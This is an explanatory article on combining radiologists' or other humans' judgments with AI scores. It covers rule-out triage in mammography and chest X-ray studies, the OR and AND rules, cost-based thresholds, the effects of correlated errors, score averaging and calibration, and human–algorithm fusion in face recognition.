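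Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024) also found shared false alarms in *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*, a simulation funded by the software's developer. They set the AI's threshold to aim for 99% sensitivity and tested it on two American datasets and one British one. The AI closed 41.6%, 19.5% and 36.8% of the examinations as negative, but prevented only 31.1%, 11.9% and 17.1% of the false recalls. Healthy women whom radiologists recall tend to have something odd on the image, and the AI often flags it too. Benign biopsies fell by only 5.9% to 7.4%. The AI missed only 2 of the 969 cancers that the radiologists had found across the three datasets.

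The share of cancers lost for a given workload saving varies a great deal with the software and the population, so a clinic that knows only that a product "halves the reading" knows very little about its safety. Fan and colleagues reanalysed American results by Yala and colleagues, in which closing half of the cases lowered sensitivity from 90.6% to 82.7% and so lost about 9% of the cancers that the radiologists had found. In the Norwegian density study, closing 55.4% of the cases (scores 1–5) would have lost 15 of 688 cancers, or 2.2%.

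Pooled results can hide this. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that triage designs, including rule-out, reduced recalls by 11% and left cancer detection about the same (a ratio of 1.02). But each study set its threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity, so the stable detection was partly a result of that choice.

### Rule-out on chest X-rays

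Studies of chest X-rays test the AI's half of the rule on a much larger scale. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies in which AI separated normal films from abnormal ones. Four of these studies drew on different populations: Dyer and colleagues used films of British hospital patients, Yoo and colleagues a South Korean health-screening programme, AlJasmi and colleagues visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, and Subramanian and colleagues films from several sites in India.

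| Study | Films | Share closed | Abnormal films closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyer | 3,887 | 15.0% | 13 of 3,307 (0.4%) |
| Yoo | 5,887 | 42.9% | 18 of 650 (2.8%) |
| AlJasmi | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) |
| Subramanian | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33.3%) |

These are the AI's own misses, so they set an upper limit on the combined sensitivity. In the Indian data, the AI would have left a radiologist only about 2,000 of a million films to read, and even a perfect radiologist could have found no more than two-thirds of the abnormal films. In the Korean data, the limit is 97.2%. The net loss from adding the AI could be much smaller than the last column suggests if radiologists would have missed many of the same films, but the review's counts don't include the radiologists' calls. Vasilev and colleagues judged both million-film studies to be at high risk of bias.

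The share of films the AI can close depends on how many patients are healthy, as well as on the threshold. About 85% of Dyer's films were abnormal, so even a flawless AI could have closed only about 15%. Rule-out saves the most reading when nearly all patients are healthy.

### When the reader's threshold moves

All of these simulations assume that the person reads the remaining cases as before, which is doubtful. In the example, 1 in 100 people is ill, but once the AI has removed the cases it reads as negative, 80 of the remaining 1,070 people are ill, or about 1 in 13. A faint shadow is therefore more likely to be cancer than it was in the full group, and a radiologist who takes this into account will recall more people. Knowing that the software didn't clear a case could also contribute to this increase.

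Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, show how large the shift can be. Three radiologists read mammograms of 758 women from CSAW-CC, half of whom had cancer, working in pairs and discussing every flagged case. Nobody told them how common cancer was. In routine screening, the original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy ones. The study radiologists recalled 81% and cleared 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how many cancers there were and lowered their thresholds without meaning to.

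Prevalence may not explain the whole gap. The study used different radiologists from the original screening. They had no earlier images for comparison, and no patient's care depended on their answers. A list in which 50% of cases are cancer also has a far higher prevalence than rule-out would produce in screening. The direction of the shift is therefore more believable than its size.

In the clinic example, a moderate shift would make the AND rule miss fewer ill people but raise more false alarms. Suppose the human's sensitivity on the remaining cases rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. If the two readers' errors are independent, the clinic finds 72 ill people instead of 64 and raises 198 false alarms instead of 50. Extra vigilance still cannot recover the 20 ill people the AI read as negative, because the clinic has already closed their cases.

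Bernstein and colleagues explore whether such a shift could make up for the cancers missed in the cases the AI closes. With 36% of cases closed, the AND rule loses 30 cancers, while the remaining cases include 129 cancers that the radiologists had originally missed. If the radiologists caught 30% of those, they would gain about 39, more than the 30 lost. The 30% is hypothetical, and the extra vigilance would also lead to more false recalls. With 75% of cases closed, no shift could be enough, because the rule loses 141 cancers and only 66 missed ones remain to be found.

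Fan and colleagues argue that radiologists will shift their thresholds to better balance benefits and harms, so a simulation with fixed thresholds gives a lower bound on how useful the device is. The lower bound holds only if radiologists adjust by roughly the right amount. The readers in the Swedish experiment may have done so when half the cases on their list had cancer, but nobody has shown that they would if 1 case in 13 had cancer.

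A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested rule-out in a working screening programme. Examinations that the AI rated low-risk received a "normal" label with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the others, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The published abstract, reproduced on cancer.fr, reports that workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, so the trial failed to show that they stayed within its preset limit. Because detection and recalls rose by about the same proportion, the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady, as Allegretto notes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

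An AND rule with unchanged readers can't raise either figure, so the radiologists must have read the remaining third of the examinations differently. The trial can't separate the effect of a list with more suspicious examinations from that of the AI support. The two may even have opposite effects. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues repeated their experiment with the AI's marks and scores visible, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. In Córdoba, the increases in detection and recall came from standard digital mammography. Both rates stayed stable with tomosynthesis, although the workload fell by a similar amount with each.

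## Choosing between OR and AND: shared errors and the cost of mistakes

Compared with the human alone, OR gives fewer misses but more false alarms, and AND does the reverse. Whether either trade is worth making depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Once a clinic has put a number on that, it can calculate the answer.

### The cost test

Take the people whom only the AI flags, and let p be the share of them who are ill. If the rule calls this whole cell positive, the healthy people in it become false alarms, and the average cost per person is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If the rule calls the cell negative, the ill people in it become misses, and the average cost is p × the cost of a miss. Calling the cell positive is cheaper when

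p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The right-hand side depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the right-hand side is 1/51, so the rule should call a cell positive when more than about 2% of the people in it are ill, which means fewer than 50 healthy people for each ill one.

For the two example readers, with independent errors, the four cells look like this:

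| Cell | Ill people | Healthy people | Share ill | Healthy people per ill person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 64 | 50 | 56% | 0.8 |
| Human only positive | 16 | 445 | 3.5% | 28 |
| AI only positive | 16 | 941 | 1.7% | 59 |
| Both negative | 4 | 8,464 | 0.05% | 2,116 |

If a miss is less than 28 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should treat all disagreements as negative, which is the AND rule. If it is between 28 and 59 times as bad, the clinic should follow the human reading alone. Above 59, the OR rule is best. Following the AI alone is never the best choice here, because the clinic would recall people flagged only by the AI while clearing those flagged only by the human, who are twice as likely to be ill.

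The same order holds for any pair of readers. As misses become more harmful, the best rule changes from AND to following one reader alone, and then to OR. This happens because the first type of disagreement worth calling positive is the one in which illness is more common.

Broemeling uses invented data on CT and MRI scans for lung cancer. OR has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a false-alarm rate of 0.58, and AND has 0.37 and 0.09. Broemeling leaves the choice between them to "personal preference", but under the cost test it depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Of the 21 verified patients with only a positive CT scan, 12 had cancer, and of the 22 with only a positive MRI scan, 9 did. OR is therefore best if a miss is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, AND is best if it is less than 0.75 times as bad, and CT alone is best in between. Cancer is so common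 in these data that almost any doctor would choose OR.

The test leaves out the time and money the readings take. A clinic short of radiologists may prefer AND even when the harm from a miss is slightly above the break-even figure, because rule-out saves so much reading.

### Likelihood ratios and prevalence

Like a predictive value, the share of ill people in a cell changes with prevalence. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately. For a given cell, it is the share of all ill people who fall in that cell divided by the share of all healthy people who do. In the example, 16% of ill people and 4.5% of healthy people are in the human-only cell, a ratio of 3.6. For the AI-only cell it is 1.7. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of disease in the whole group gives the odds within the cell, so the cost test becomes

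likelihood ratio × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

In the textbook chapter *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, Newman and Kohn (2018) calculate these ratios for two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome: a thick layer of fluid at the back of the neck and a missing nasal bone. The data cover 5,556 fetuses, 6% of which had the condition.

| Signs present | Affected | Unaffected | Likelihood ratio | Share affected |
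|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 158 | 36 | 68.8 | 81% |
| Missing nasal bone only | 71 | 93 | 12 | 43% |
| Thick neck fluid only | 54 | 442 | 1.9 | 11% |
| Neither | 50 | 4,652 | 0.2 | 1% |

Suppose a doctor recommends chorionic villus sampling, an invasive test of the placenta, when the probability of the condition is above 15%. A missing nasal bone alone is then enough to recommend the test, but thick neck fluid alone is not. The doctor should go by the nasal bone and ignore the neck fluid, so neither OR nor AND is right. At a threshold of 5%, either sign alone is enough, so OR is right. AND is right only if the threshold is above 43%.

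These pregnancies were at unusually high risk. If the likelihood ratios were the same in a group where only 0.5% of fetuses had the condition, the probability would be about 6% with a missing nasal bone alone and about 26% with both signs, so AND would be the right rule at the 15% threshold.

Likelihood ratios don't always carry over this well from one group of patients to another. Newman and Kohn describe a 1992 study by Lachs and colleagues of a urine dipstick for infection. The dipstick used an OR rule, counting as positive if either of two chemical tests was positive. In patients whose symptoms already made infection likely, its sensitivity was 92% and its specificity was 42%. In the other patients, its sensitivity was 56% and its specificity was 78%. People with clear symptoms tend to have more severe infections, which are easier to detect.

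Likelihood ratios can also compare a combined test with one of its parts. In 2002, Macaskill, Walter and colleagues did this for Pap smears and HPV tests, which doctors use to screen for cervical cancer. A combination is clearly superior if its positive results are stronger evidence of disease and its negative results are stronger evidence of health. The OR rule usually meets only the second condition. In the example, the likelihood ratio of a positive result falls from 16 for the human alone to 6.6 for the OR rule, which makes it weaker evidence of disease. The ratio of a negative result falls from 0.21 to 0.05, which makes it much stronger evidence of health. When neither option is superior, Macaskill and colleagues compare the extra true positives with the extra false positives. For an OR rule that adds AI to a human, those are the ill and healthy people in the AI-only cell.

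*Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance* pooled ten studies of cervical screening in Africa and India to count the extra false positives per additional case in the same way, and to test whether the gain in detection went beyond chance. This test is sensible because, under OR, even a second reader that flags people at random finds more cases. Software that flagged a random tenth of the people in the example would find 2 of the 20 ill people the human missed, but with about 470 false alarms for each.

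McClish, Wilk and Schubert (2019), in *Choosing between the BP and BN sequential strategies*, used the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) to compare OR, AND and single tests over many combinations of test characteristics. A combination rule scored highest in about 75% of cases, with OR and AND preferred about equally often.

The Youden index has a built-in weighting of misses against false alarms, because it values a percentage point of sensitivity the same as a percentage point of specificity. At a prevalence of 1%, a point of specificity covers 99 times as many people as a point of sensitivity, so one miss lowers the index as much as 99 false alarms. For the example readers, the index is higher with OR, but a clinic that considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms should use AND with the same readers.

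McClish and colleagues also found that AND tended to perform better when the first test's scores varied much more among healthy people than among ill people, and OR tended to do so in the opposite case. A likely reason is that when healthy people's scores vary much more, a very low score almost always belongs to a healthy person, so a negative result is reliable. When ill people's scores vary much more, a very high score almost always belongs to an ill person, so a positive result is reliable.

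When accuracy didn't settle the choice between OR and AND, the next consideration was the cost of testing. Low prevalence favored AND because it spares most healthy people the second test.

### How shared errors change the choice

The break-even costs of 28 and 59 assume independent errors. If both example readers find the same 75 ill people instead of the same 64, each discordant cell contains 5 ill people, not 16, and the break-even costs rise to 89 and 188. A clinic that considers a miss as bad as 70 false alarms should then switch from OR to AND.

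Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. If misses are independent but the readers' errors on healthy people have a correlation of 0.2, about 130 healthy people move from each discordant cell to the cell where both readers are positive. The break-even costs fall to 20 and 51, so OR becomes worthwhile at a lower cost of a miss relative to a false alarm.

Mastrianni and colleagues prove both effects for whole ROC curves and credit a 2008 paper by Shen with noting them earlier. Previous researchers often varied both the human's and the AI's thresholds and picked the best pair for each level of specificity. Mastrianni and colleagues object that a clinic can't do this with a radiologist or purchased software, so they fix the AI's threshold and vary only the human's.

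The resulting curve covers only part of the ROC plot, because the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the AI's own under AND or fall below it under OR. The theorems are about the area under this partial curve.

The theorem on AND states that this area grows when the readers' scores become more correlated among ill people or less correlated among healthy people. The reason is visible in the formula for sensitivity:

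AND sensitivity = human sensitivity + AI sensitivity − 1 + share of ill people both readers miss

If each reader's own sensitivity stays fixed, only the last term can change, and it grows with the correlation. The theorem on OR is the reverse. Its area grows when the scores become less correlated among ill people or more correlated among healthy people, because

OR sensitivity = 1 − share of ill people both readers miss

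The same formulas give the false-alarm rates, with false-alarm rates in place of sensitivities and the share of healthy people whom both readers clear in place of the share of ill people both miss. A strong correlation among healthy people therefore raises false alarms under AND and lowers them under OR. (One sentence in the paper describes rule-in as requiring a positive result from both readers, which is the AND rule. The equations beside it correctly describe OR.)

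The readers' separate accuracy figures don't determine how many ill people both miss, so Mastrianni and colleagues use a copula to fill the gap. A copula is a function that turns two separate rates into a joint rate, given how strongly the two are associated. For independent readers it is simple multiplication, so two miss rates of 20% give 4%. The Clayton copula, one of several they use, is

C(u, v) = (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ)

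Here u and v are the two miss rates and θ sets the strength of the association. With θ = 2 and two miss rates of 0.20, the result is 1/√49, or 14.3%. For the example readers, AND sensitivity rises from 0.64 to 0.74 and OR sensitivity falls from 0.96 to 0.86. When θ is 2, the readers agree 75% of the time on which of two randomly chosen ill people looks more suspicious.

The choice of copula affects the numbers. The Clayton copula puts the strongest agreement among low scores, as if both readers missed the same faint cases. The Gumbel copula puts it among high scores. With Gumbel and the same 75% agreement on pairs, both example readers would miss only 10.3%. The theorems hold for both copulas, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

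Mastrianni and colleagues measured the correlation between radiologists' assessments and AI scores in three sets of mammograms: the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset (EMBED) from Atlanta, the Swedish CSAW-CC collection, and a Dutch reader study from Radboud University.

| Data | Correlation among healthy cases | Correlation among cancers |
|---|---|---|
| EMBED | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| CSAW-CC | 0.07 | 0.67 |
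| Radboud | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The correlation is higher among cancers in all three, which favors AND. The figures for EMBED and CSAW-CC are rough because the radiologists recorded only a BI-RADS category or a yes/no decision. OR could still be the better rule for a clinic, depending on how it weighs missed cancers against false positives.

Some correlation is likely in both groups. Newman and Kohn point out that two tests may measure much the same thing, that a disease can be mild in one patient and severe in another, and that people without the disease can have other conditions that resemble it. In the ultrasound data, the nasal bone was missing in 7.5% of unaffected fetuses with thick neck fluid and 2.0% of those without it. Newman and Kohn suggest that some normal fetuses develop slowly and so show both signs.

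Researchers have to measure the correlation separately in ill and healthy people. In a sample where half the people are ill, the two example readers' calls would have a correlation of 0.53 even if their errors were independent, because both tend to flag ill people.

### A worked example with American mammograms

The EMBED results are detailed enough to apply the cost test to a real radiologist–AI pair. Mastrianni and colleagues used each patient's earliest screening examination and included only patients whose outcome they could establish. Their test set had 119 images with cancer and 271 without. The AI was a publicly available program that came second in a 2023 competition on detecting breast cancer. It performed worse than the radiologists, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.789 against 0.847.

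At the strictest of the three thresholds tested, the AI had a sensitivity of 0.723 and a specificity of 0.70. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 0.763 and a specificity of 0.768. Combining the two readings with AND gave a sensitivity of 0.622 and a specificity of 0.934.

Mastrianni and colleagues don't report OR for these images, but it follows from the other figures. The OR sensitivity is 0.763 + 0.723 − 0.622 = 0.864. The OR false-alarm rate is 0.232 + 0.300 − 0.066 = 0.466, so the specificity is 0.534.

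The calculation below applies these rates to 100,000 women with a cancer prevalence of 0.6%, about the same as in the Million Women counts.

| Choice | Cancers found (of 600) | False alarms (of 99,400) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 373 | 6,560 |
| Radiologist alone | 458 | 23,061 |
| OR | 518 | 46,320 |

Compared with AND, the radiologist alone finds about 85 more cancers and raises about 16,500 more false alarms, or about 195 per extra cancer. Compared with the radiologist alone, OR raises about 384 more false alarms for each extra cancer it finds. AND is therefore best if a missed cancer does less harm than about 195 false alarms, the radiologist alone is best if it does as much harm as 195 to 384, and OR is best if it does more. The AI alone is never the best choice, because it finds fewer cancers than the radiologist and raises more false alarms.

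The answer is very different for the test set, where 31% of the images showed cancer. There, OR is the best rule if a miss is worse than about 5 false alarms. Someone who considered a miss as bad as 20 false alarms and looked only at the test set would choose OR, although AND is the better rule for ordinary screening.

Assuming independence would also have been misleading. It gives an AND sensitivity of 0.552 instead of the actual 0.622, and break-even costs of about 127 and 223 instead of 195 and 384.

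All of these break-even costs are imprecise because only about 17 cancers were in the radiologist-only cell and about 12 in the AI-only cell. Sampling error in those two counts alone gives a range of roughly 130 to 300 for the lower break-even cost and 230 to 660 for the higher one. The test images may also differ from those in routine screening. The radiologists flagged 23% of the healthy images in the test set, but only 12% of all images in the larger group it came from.

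The clinic can also apply the cost test to the AI's threshold. At a more lenient setting, the AI had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.50, and the AND rule reached 0.697 and 0.882. By the same calculation as before, OR would reach 0.916 and 0.386. With both settings available and a prevalence of 0.6%, the best choices are:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 115 | AND, strict AI |
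| 115–286 | AND, lenient AI |
| 286–384 | Radiologist alone |
| 384–471 | OR, strict AI |
| Above 471 | OR, lenient AI |

The range in which the radiologist should work alone has shrunk by almost half, from 195–384 to 286–384. A rule that seems worse than using no AI at one threshold may be worth using at another.

### Two thresholds on one AI

A clinic can use both OR and AND by giving the AI two thresholds. Cases that score below the lower threshold are automatically negative, and cases that score above the upper threshold are automatically positive. The human's call decides the rest, so the human needs to read only those cases.

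Mastrianni and colleagues calculate the sensitivity of this rule by adding two groups of ill people and removing the overlap:

Combined sensitivity = AI sensitivity at the upper threshold + AND sensitivity at the lower threshold − AND sensitivity at the upper threshold

The last term removes the ill people above the upper threshold whom the human also flags. The false-alarm rate has the same form.

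The example AI has two suitable settings from the earlier sections: a strict threshold with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and a lenient one with 0.97 and 50%. If errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is 0.60 + 0.776 − 0.48 = 0.896, and the false-alarm rate is 0.02 + 0.025 − 0.001 = 0.044. The clinic finds about 90 ill people and raises about 436 false alarms, compared with 80 and 495 for the human alone. The human reads only about 4,800 of the 10,000 cases.

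Overlap reduces this gain too. Suppose 58 of the 80 ill people the human can find are among the 60 with the highest AI scores, and the other 22 are in the middle group. The combination then finds 82 ill people rather than 90.

The cost test shows where to set the two thresholds. The upper one matters for people whom the human would clear, and should be the AI score above which enough of them are ill to justify a recall. The lower one matters for people whom the human would flag, and should be the score below which too few of them are ill to justify a recall. Setting these thresholds requires data on how often people with a given AI score and human call turn out to be ill.

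Mastrianni and colleagues tested the two-threshold rule on the Radboud data. Twelve Dutch screening radiologists had each read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They had rated the likelihood of cancer on a scale from 0 to 100, which was fine enough to trace a radiologist's whole ROC curve instead of a single point. The researchers paired a commercial AI program, Transpara, with the radiologist who ranked sixth of the twelve (area under the curve 0.934).

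They set the lower threshold so that 45% of healthy women scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 5% did. They then tried AND with the lower threshold, OR with the upper one, and the combined rule with both. Every combination outperformed the radiologist but not the AI alone.

The study included only 75 healthy women, so about four of them determined the upper threshold, and another radiologist might have done better or worse. But the result is consistent with the AI being much stronger than the radiologist. Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that a combination is more likely to outperform both readers when they are closely matched. The rule also discards much of the information in a strong AI's scores, because it ignores differences between scores that fall between the two thresholds and lets the weaker reader decide all of those cases.

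## Averaging the human score and the AI score

Averaging takes into account how confident each reading is, which OR and AND ignore. The clinic puts both scores on one scale, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and calls the case positive if the sum reaches a threshold. The weights add up to 1, and setting both to 0.5 gives the ordinary average.

Getting both scores onto one scale takes some care. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, studied a task in which a person and a program each judge whether two photographs show the same face. The people gave ratings from 1 (sure it is the same person) to 5 (sure it is not), while the program measured the distance between the two images on a scale of its own. The researchers stretched the distances to fit the range of the ratings:

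rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating

If the distances run from 10 to 50, a distance of 20 becomes a 2 on the five-point scale. The smallest and largest distances determine the conversion, so one unusual pair of photographs with a distance of 90 would change that 2 to a 1.5.

Shen, Shamout and colleagues (2021) used another common method in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound*. They subtracted the mean from each score and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that both readers' scores had the same mean and spread. Without a step like this, the reader whose scores vary more has more influence on the average. If a radiologist's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the AI's scores have one of 0.5, equal weights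 give the radiologist four times as much influence. Both methods need a batch of cases, so a clinic has to use earlier patients' scores to set the conversion before it can score a new patient.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

If the human and the AI both give probabilities, their scores are already on the same scale. The clinic can average either the probabilities or their log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p).

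Suppose a radiologist puts a woman's chance of cancer at 5% and the AI puts it at 0.1%. The average probability is 2.55%. The log-odds are −2.94 and −6.91. Their average is −4.93, which converts back to a probability of 0.72%. A clinic that considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms recalls women whose chance of cancer is above about 2%. It would recall this woman if it averaged probabilities and clear her if it averaged log-odds.

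If the AI's estimate had been 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the average probability would hardly have changed (2.51%), but the log-odds average would have fallen to 0.23%. Averaging log-odds therefore lets a very confident "no" outweigh a mild "yes". This helps if the AI's tiny probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, the result is determined by the least reliable part of the AI's scale, and a reported probability of exactly zero makes the combined probability zero regardless of the radiologist's reading.

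### Why calibrated readers can have an uncalibrated average

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the averaging of forecasters' probabilities, known as the linear opinion pool, back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. Even if every forecaster is calibrated, the average usually isn't, which Hora first showed in 2004, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026).

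Take 1,000 people, half of them ill, and two readers who only ever say 0.8 or 0.2. Both are calibrated, so 80% of the people to whom either reader gives 0.8 are ill. If their errors are independent, the averages come out like this:

| Average | Ill people | Healthy people | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (both say 0.8) | 320 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.5 (they differ) | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 0.2 (both say 0.2) | 20 | 320 | 6% |

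When both readers give a score of 0.8, each has separate evidence of illness, so their combined evidence is stronger than either reader's alone. Averaging the scores still gives 0.8, which doesn't reflect the stronger evidence. Averaging log-odds doesn't help, because it also gives 0.8. If the two readers had used exactly the same evidence, they would always have agreed, and 0.8 would have been right.

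The average is underconfident, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the degree of underconfidence depends on how much the forecasts disagree. The error in each case is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). If the averages in the table were accurate probabilities, the expected mean squared error would be 0.189, but the actual error is 0.131. The difference of 0.058 is twice the mean squared distance between the readers' estimates and their average (0.029).

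This underconfidence matters when the threshold comes from a calculation such as the cost test. If a clinic wants to treat everyone with a chance of illness above 90% and sets the threshold for the average score at 0.9, it would treat nobody in the table, although 340 people qualify. With a threshold of 0.7, it would treat exactly those 340. The underconfidence doesn't change the order of the cases, so it doesn't affect the ROC curve.

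A clinic can also correct the average afterwards. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through an S-shaped or bowed curve with two adjustable parameters. With both parameters set to 3, an average of 0.8 becomes 0.942, 0.5 stays the same and 0.2 becomes 0.058. These values almost exactly match the shares in the table. On real data, someone has to estimate the two parameters from past cases.

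*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) examines a different correction, which multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, two estimates of 0.8 combine to give 0.94, which is higher than either reader's estimate. The paper's simulations score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Under this score, a few cases in which the correction moves the estimate away from the true outcome can outweigh many small gains.

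For example, if both readers give a probability of 0.95, the factor of 2 raises this to 0.997. Under the logarithmic score, that change lowers the score for one healthy case by as much as it raises the total for about 60 ill ones. If the readers share their evidence, about 1 in 20 of these cases will be healthy, so the correction loses far more than it gains.

Averaging two readers' estimates, or doubling the average log-odds, gives the wrong answer when a disease is rare. Suppose 1% of women have cancer, and two readers with independent errors each put a woman's chance at 10%. Each reader has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, so together the evidence multiplies them by 121 and raises the chance to 55%. Averaging the readers' probabilities or log-odds gives 10%. Doubling the log-odds gives 1.2%, because it pushes every estimate below 50% towards zero. The correct calculation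 for independent readers adds their log-odds and then subtracts the log-odds of the prevalence, which both readers had already included.

### Why averaging can raise the whole ROC curve

Suppose each reader's scores are normally distributed among healthy people and among ill people, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The mean score is 0 for healthy people and higher for ill people. The difference between the two means, called the reader's separation, determines the whole ROC curve. The area under the curve is Φ(separation ÷ √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

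Two equally good readers each have a separation of 1.5. Averaging their scores leaves the means at 0 and 1.5 but reduces the spread, because one reader's random overestimate often meets an underestimate from the other. If r is the correlation between their scores within each group, the standard deviation of the average is √((1 + r) ÷ 2). Dividing the gap of 1.5 by this smaller spread gives the new separation:

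| | Separation | Area under the curve | Sensitivity at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1.50 | 0.856 | 44% |
| Average, correlation 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.890 | 53% |
| Average, independent | 2.12 | 0.933 | 68% |

Because the separation grows, sensitivity rises at every false-alarm rate, so the average achieves complementarity.

Averaging also beats OR and AND in this model. Suppose the two readers are independent and the clinic can choose any threshold, as long as it is the same for both. At a combined false-alarm rate of 5%, OR finds 54% of ill people, AND finds 59% and averaging finds 68%. Under AND, a score just below one reader's threshold makes the case negative however high the other score is, whereas averaging lets the high score make up for the slightly low one. Under OR, a case is negative when both scores fall just below the threshold, even though both were nearly high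 enough.

Unlike OR and AND, averaging is hurt by correlation among both ill and healthy people, because noise shared by the two scores doesn't cancel. In this model, the area under the curve depends on the mean of the correlations in the two groups. With the EMBED correlations that Mastrianni and colleagues measured (0.09 and 0.40), two readers with a separation of 1.5 would reach an area of 0.911. The Swedish and Dutch pairs of correlations each have a mean of 0.37, which gives an area of 0.900. Real pairs of equally good readers can therefore expect roughly 60% to 70% of the gain that independent readers would get.

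### When the weaker reader drags the average down

Suppose one reader has a separation of 0.5 and the other 2.0, with independent errors. The means of the averaged scores are then 1.25 apart and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the separation is 1.77. The area under the curve is 0.921 for the stronger reader alone and 0.894 for the average, so the clinic would do better to use only the stronger reader.

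In general, an equal-weight average has a separation of

(weaker + stronger) ÷ √(2(1 + r))

For this to exceed the stronger reader's separation, the readers must satisfy

weaker ÷ stronger > √(2(1 + r)) − 1

The last column of this table applies the condition to a stronger reader with an area under the curve of 0.90.

| Correlation | Smallest useful ratio | Weaker reader's area must exceed |
|---|---|---|
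| 0 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A much weaker reader can improve the average if its errors are independent of the other reader's, but one that mostly repeats the other's errors has to be nearly as good to help.

Unequal weights avoid the loss but may gain very little. For the readers with separations of 0.5 and 2.0, the best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, which give a separation of 2.06. If their scores have a correlation of 0.25, however, the best weight for the weaker reader is zero. Finding the best weights requires past cases with known outcomes. *From ACR O‐RADS 2022 to Explainable Deep Learning*, a study of ovarian masses, estimated them by logistic regression.

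### Matching faces

Some of the clearest data on averaging come from face recognition, where researchers have compared many people with several programs of very different quality. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 57 forensic facial examiners up to three months to judge 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The examiners rated each pair on a seven-point scale, and their median area under the curve was 0.93. The researchers rescaled the scores of four programs to the same range and averaged them with each examiner's ratings.

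| Program | Area, program alone | Examiner plus program |
|---|---|---|
| A2015 | 0.68 | No better than one examiner |
| A2016 | 0.76 | About equal to two examiners |
| A2017a | 0.85 | About equal to two examiners |
| A2017b | 0.96 | Median of 1.0, better than two examiners |

The first row is consistent with the condition on the ratio. In the equal-spread model, A2015 had about 0.32 times the median examiner's separation, which is too low for averaging to help even if their errors were independent. Adding A2017a to an examiner already paired with A2017b brought no further gain.

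The median of 1.0 means that at least half of the pairings ranked every same-face pair above every different-face pair. With only 12 pairs of one kind and 8 of the other, a perfect score is much easier to reach than it would be in casework. The score also can't be used to detect any differences among the pairings that reached 1.0.

In a 2025 study, Phillips and colleagues examined how large the gap in accuracy between a person and a program can be before averaging their scores does harm. They used the 2018 test, with all 184 participants, and a second test in which 73 people judged 84 pairs. The participants ranged from students to professional examiners. In the second test, the program alone had an area of 0.947. Averaging its scores with each participant's raised the mean area to 0.962, but 18 of the 73 pairings did worse than the program alone, and the worst had an area of only 0.874.

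People who were more accurate than the program always gained from the pairing. Less accurate people generally helped only if their area was within 0.092 of the program's, so someone with an area of 0.855 still helped. On the 2018 test, where the program had an area of 0.958, the limit was 0.188. The participants varied more on that test, and pairing all of them with the program gave a mean area of 0.944, below the program's result.

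A system that averaged the human and AI scores only for people within the limit, and otherwise used the program's answer, had a mean of 0.969 on the second test and 0.975 on the 2018 test. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the limits using the same people whose results they reported. An employer would have to test its staff first and would still be somewhat unsure who falls within the limit.

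In the equal-spread model, the two limits correspond to correlations of about 0.37 and 0.02 between the human and program scores. Both figures are rough, because stretching scores to a common range doesn't guarantee equal spread, and the second is based on only 20 pairs of photographs. But low correlations are plausible for this task. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found that neural networks and the best human experts were equally accurate but gave different ratings of how similar faces were.

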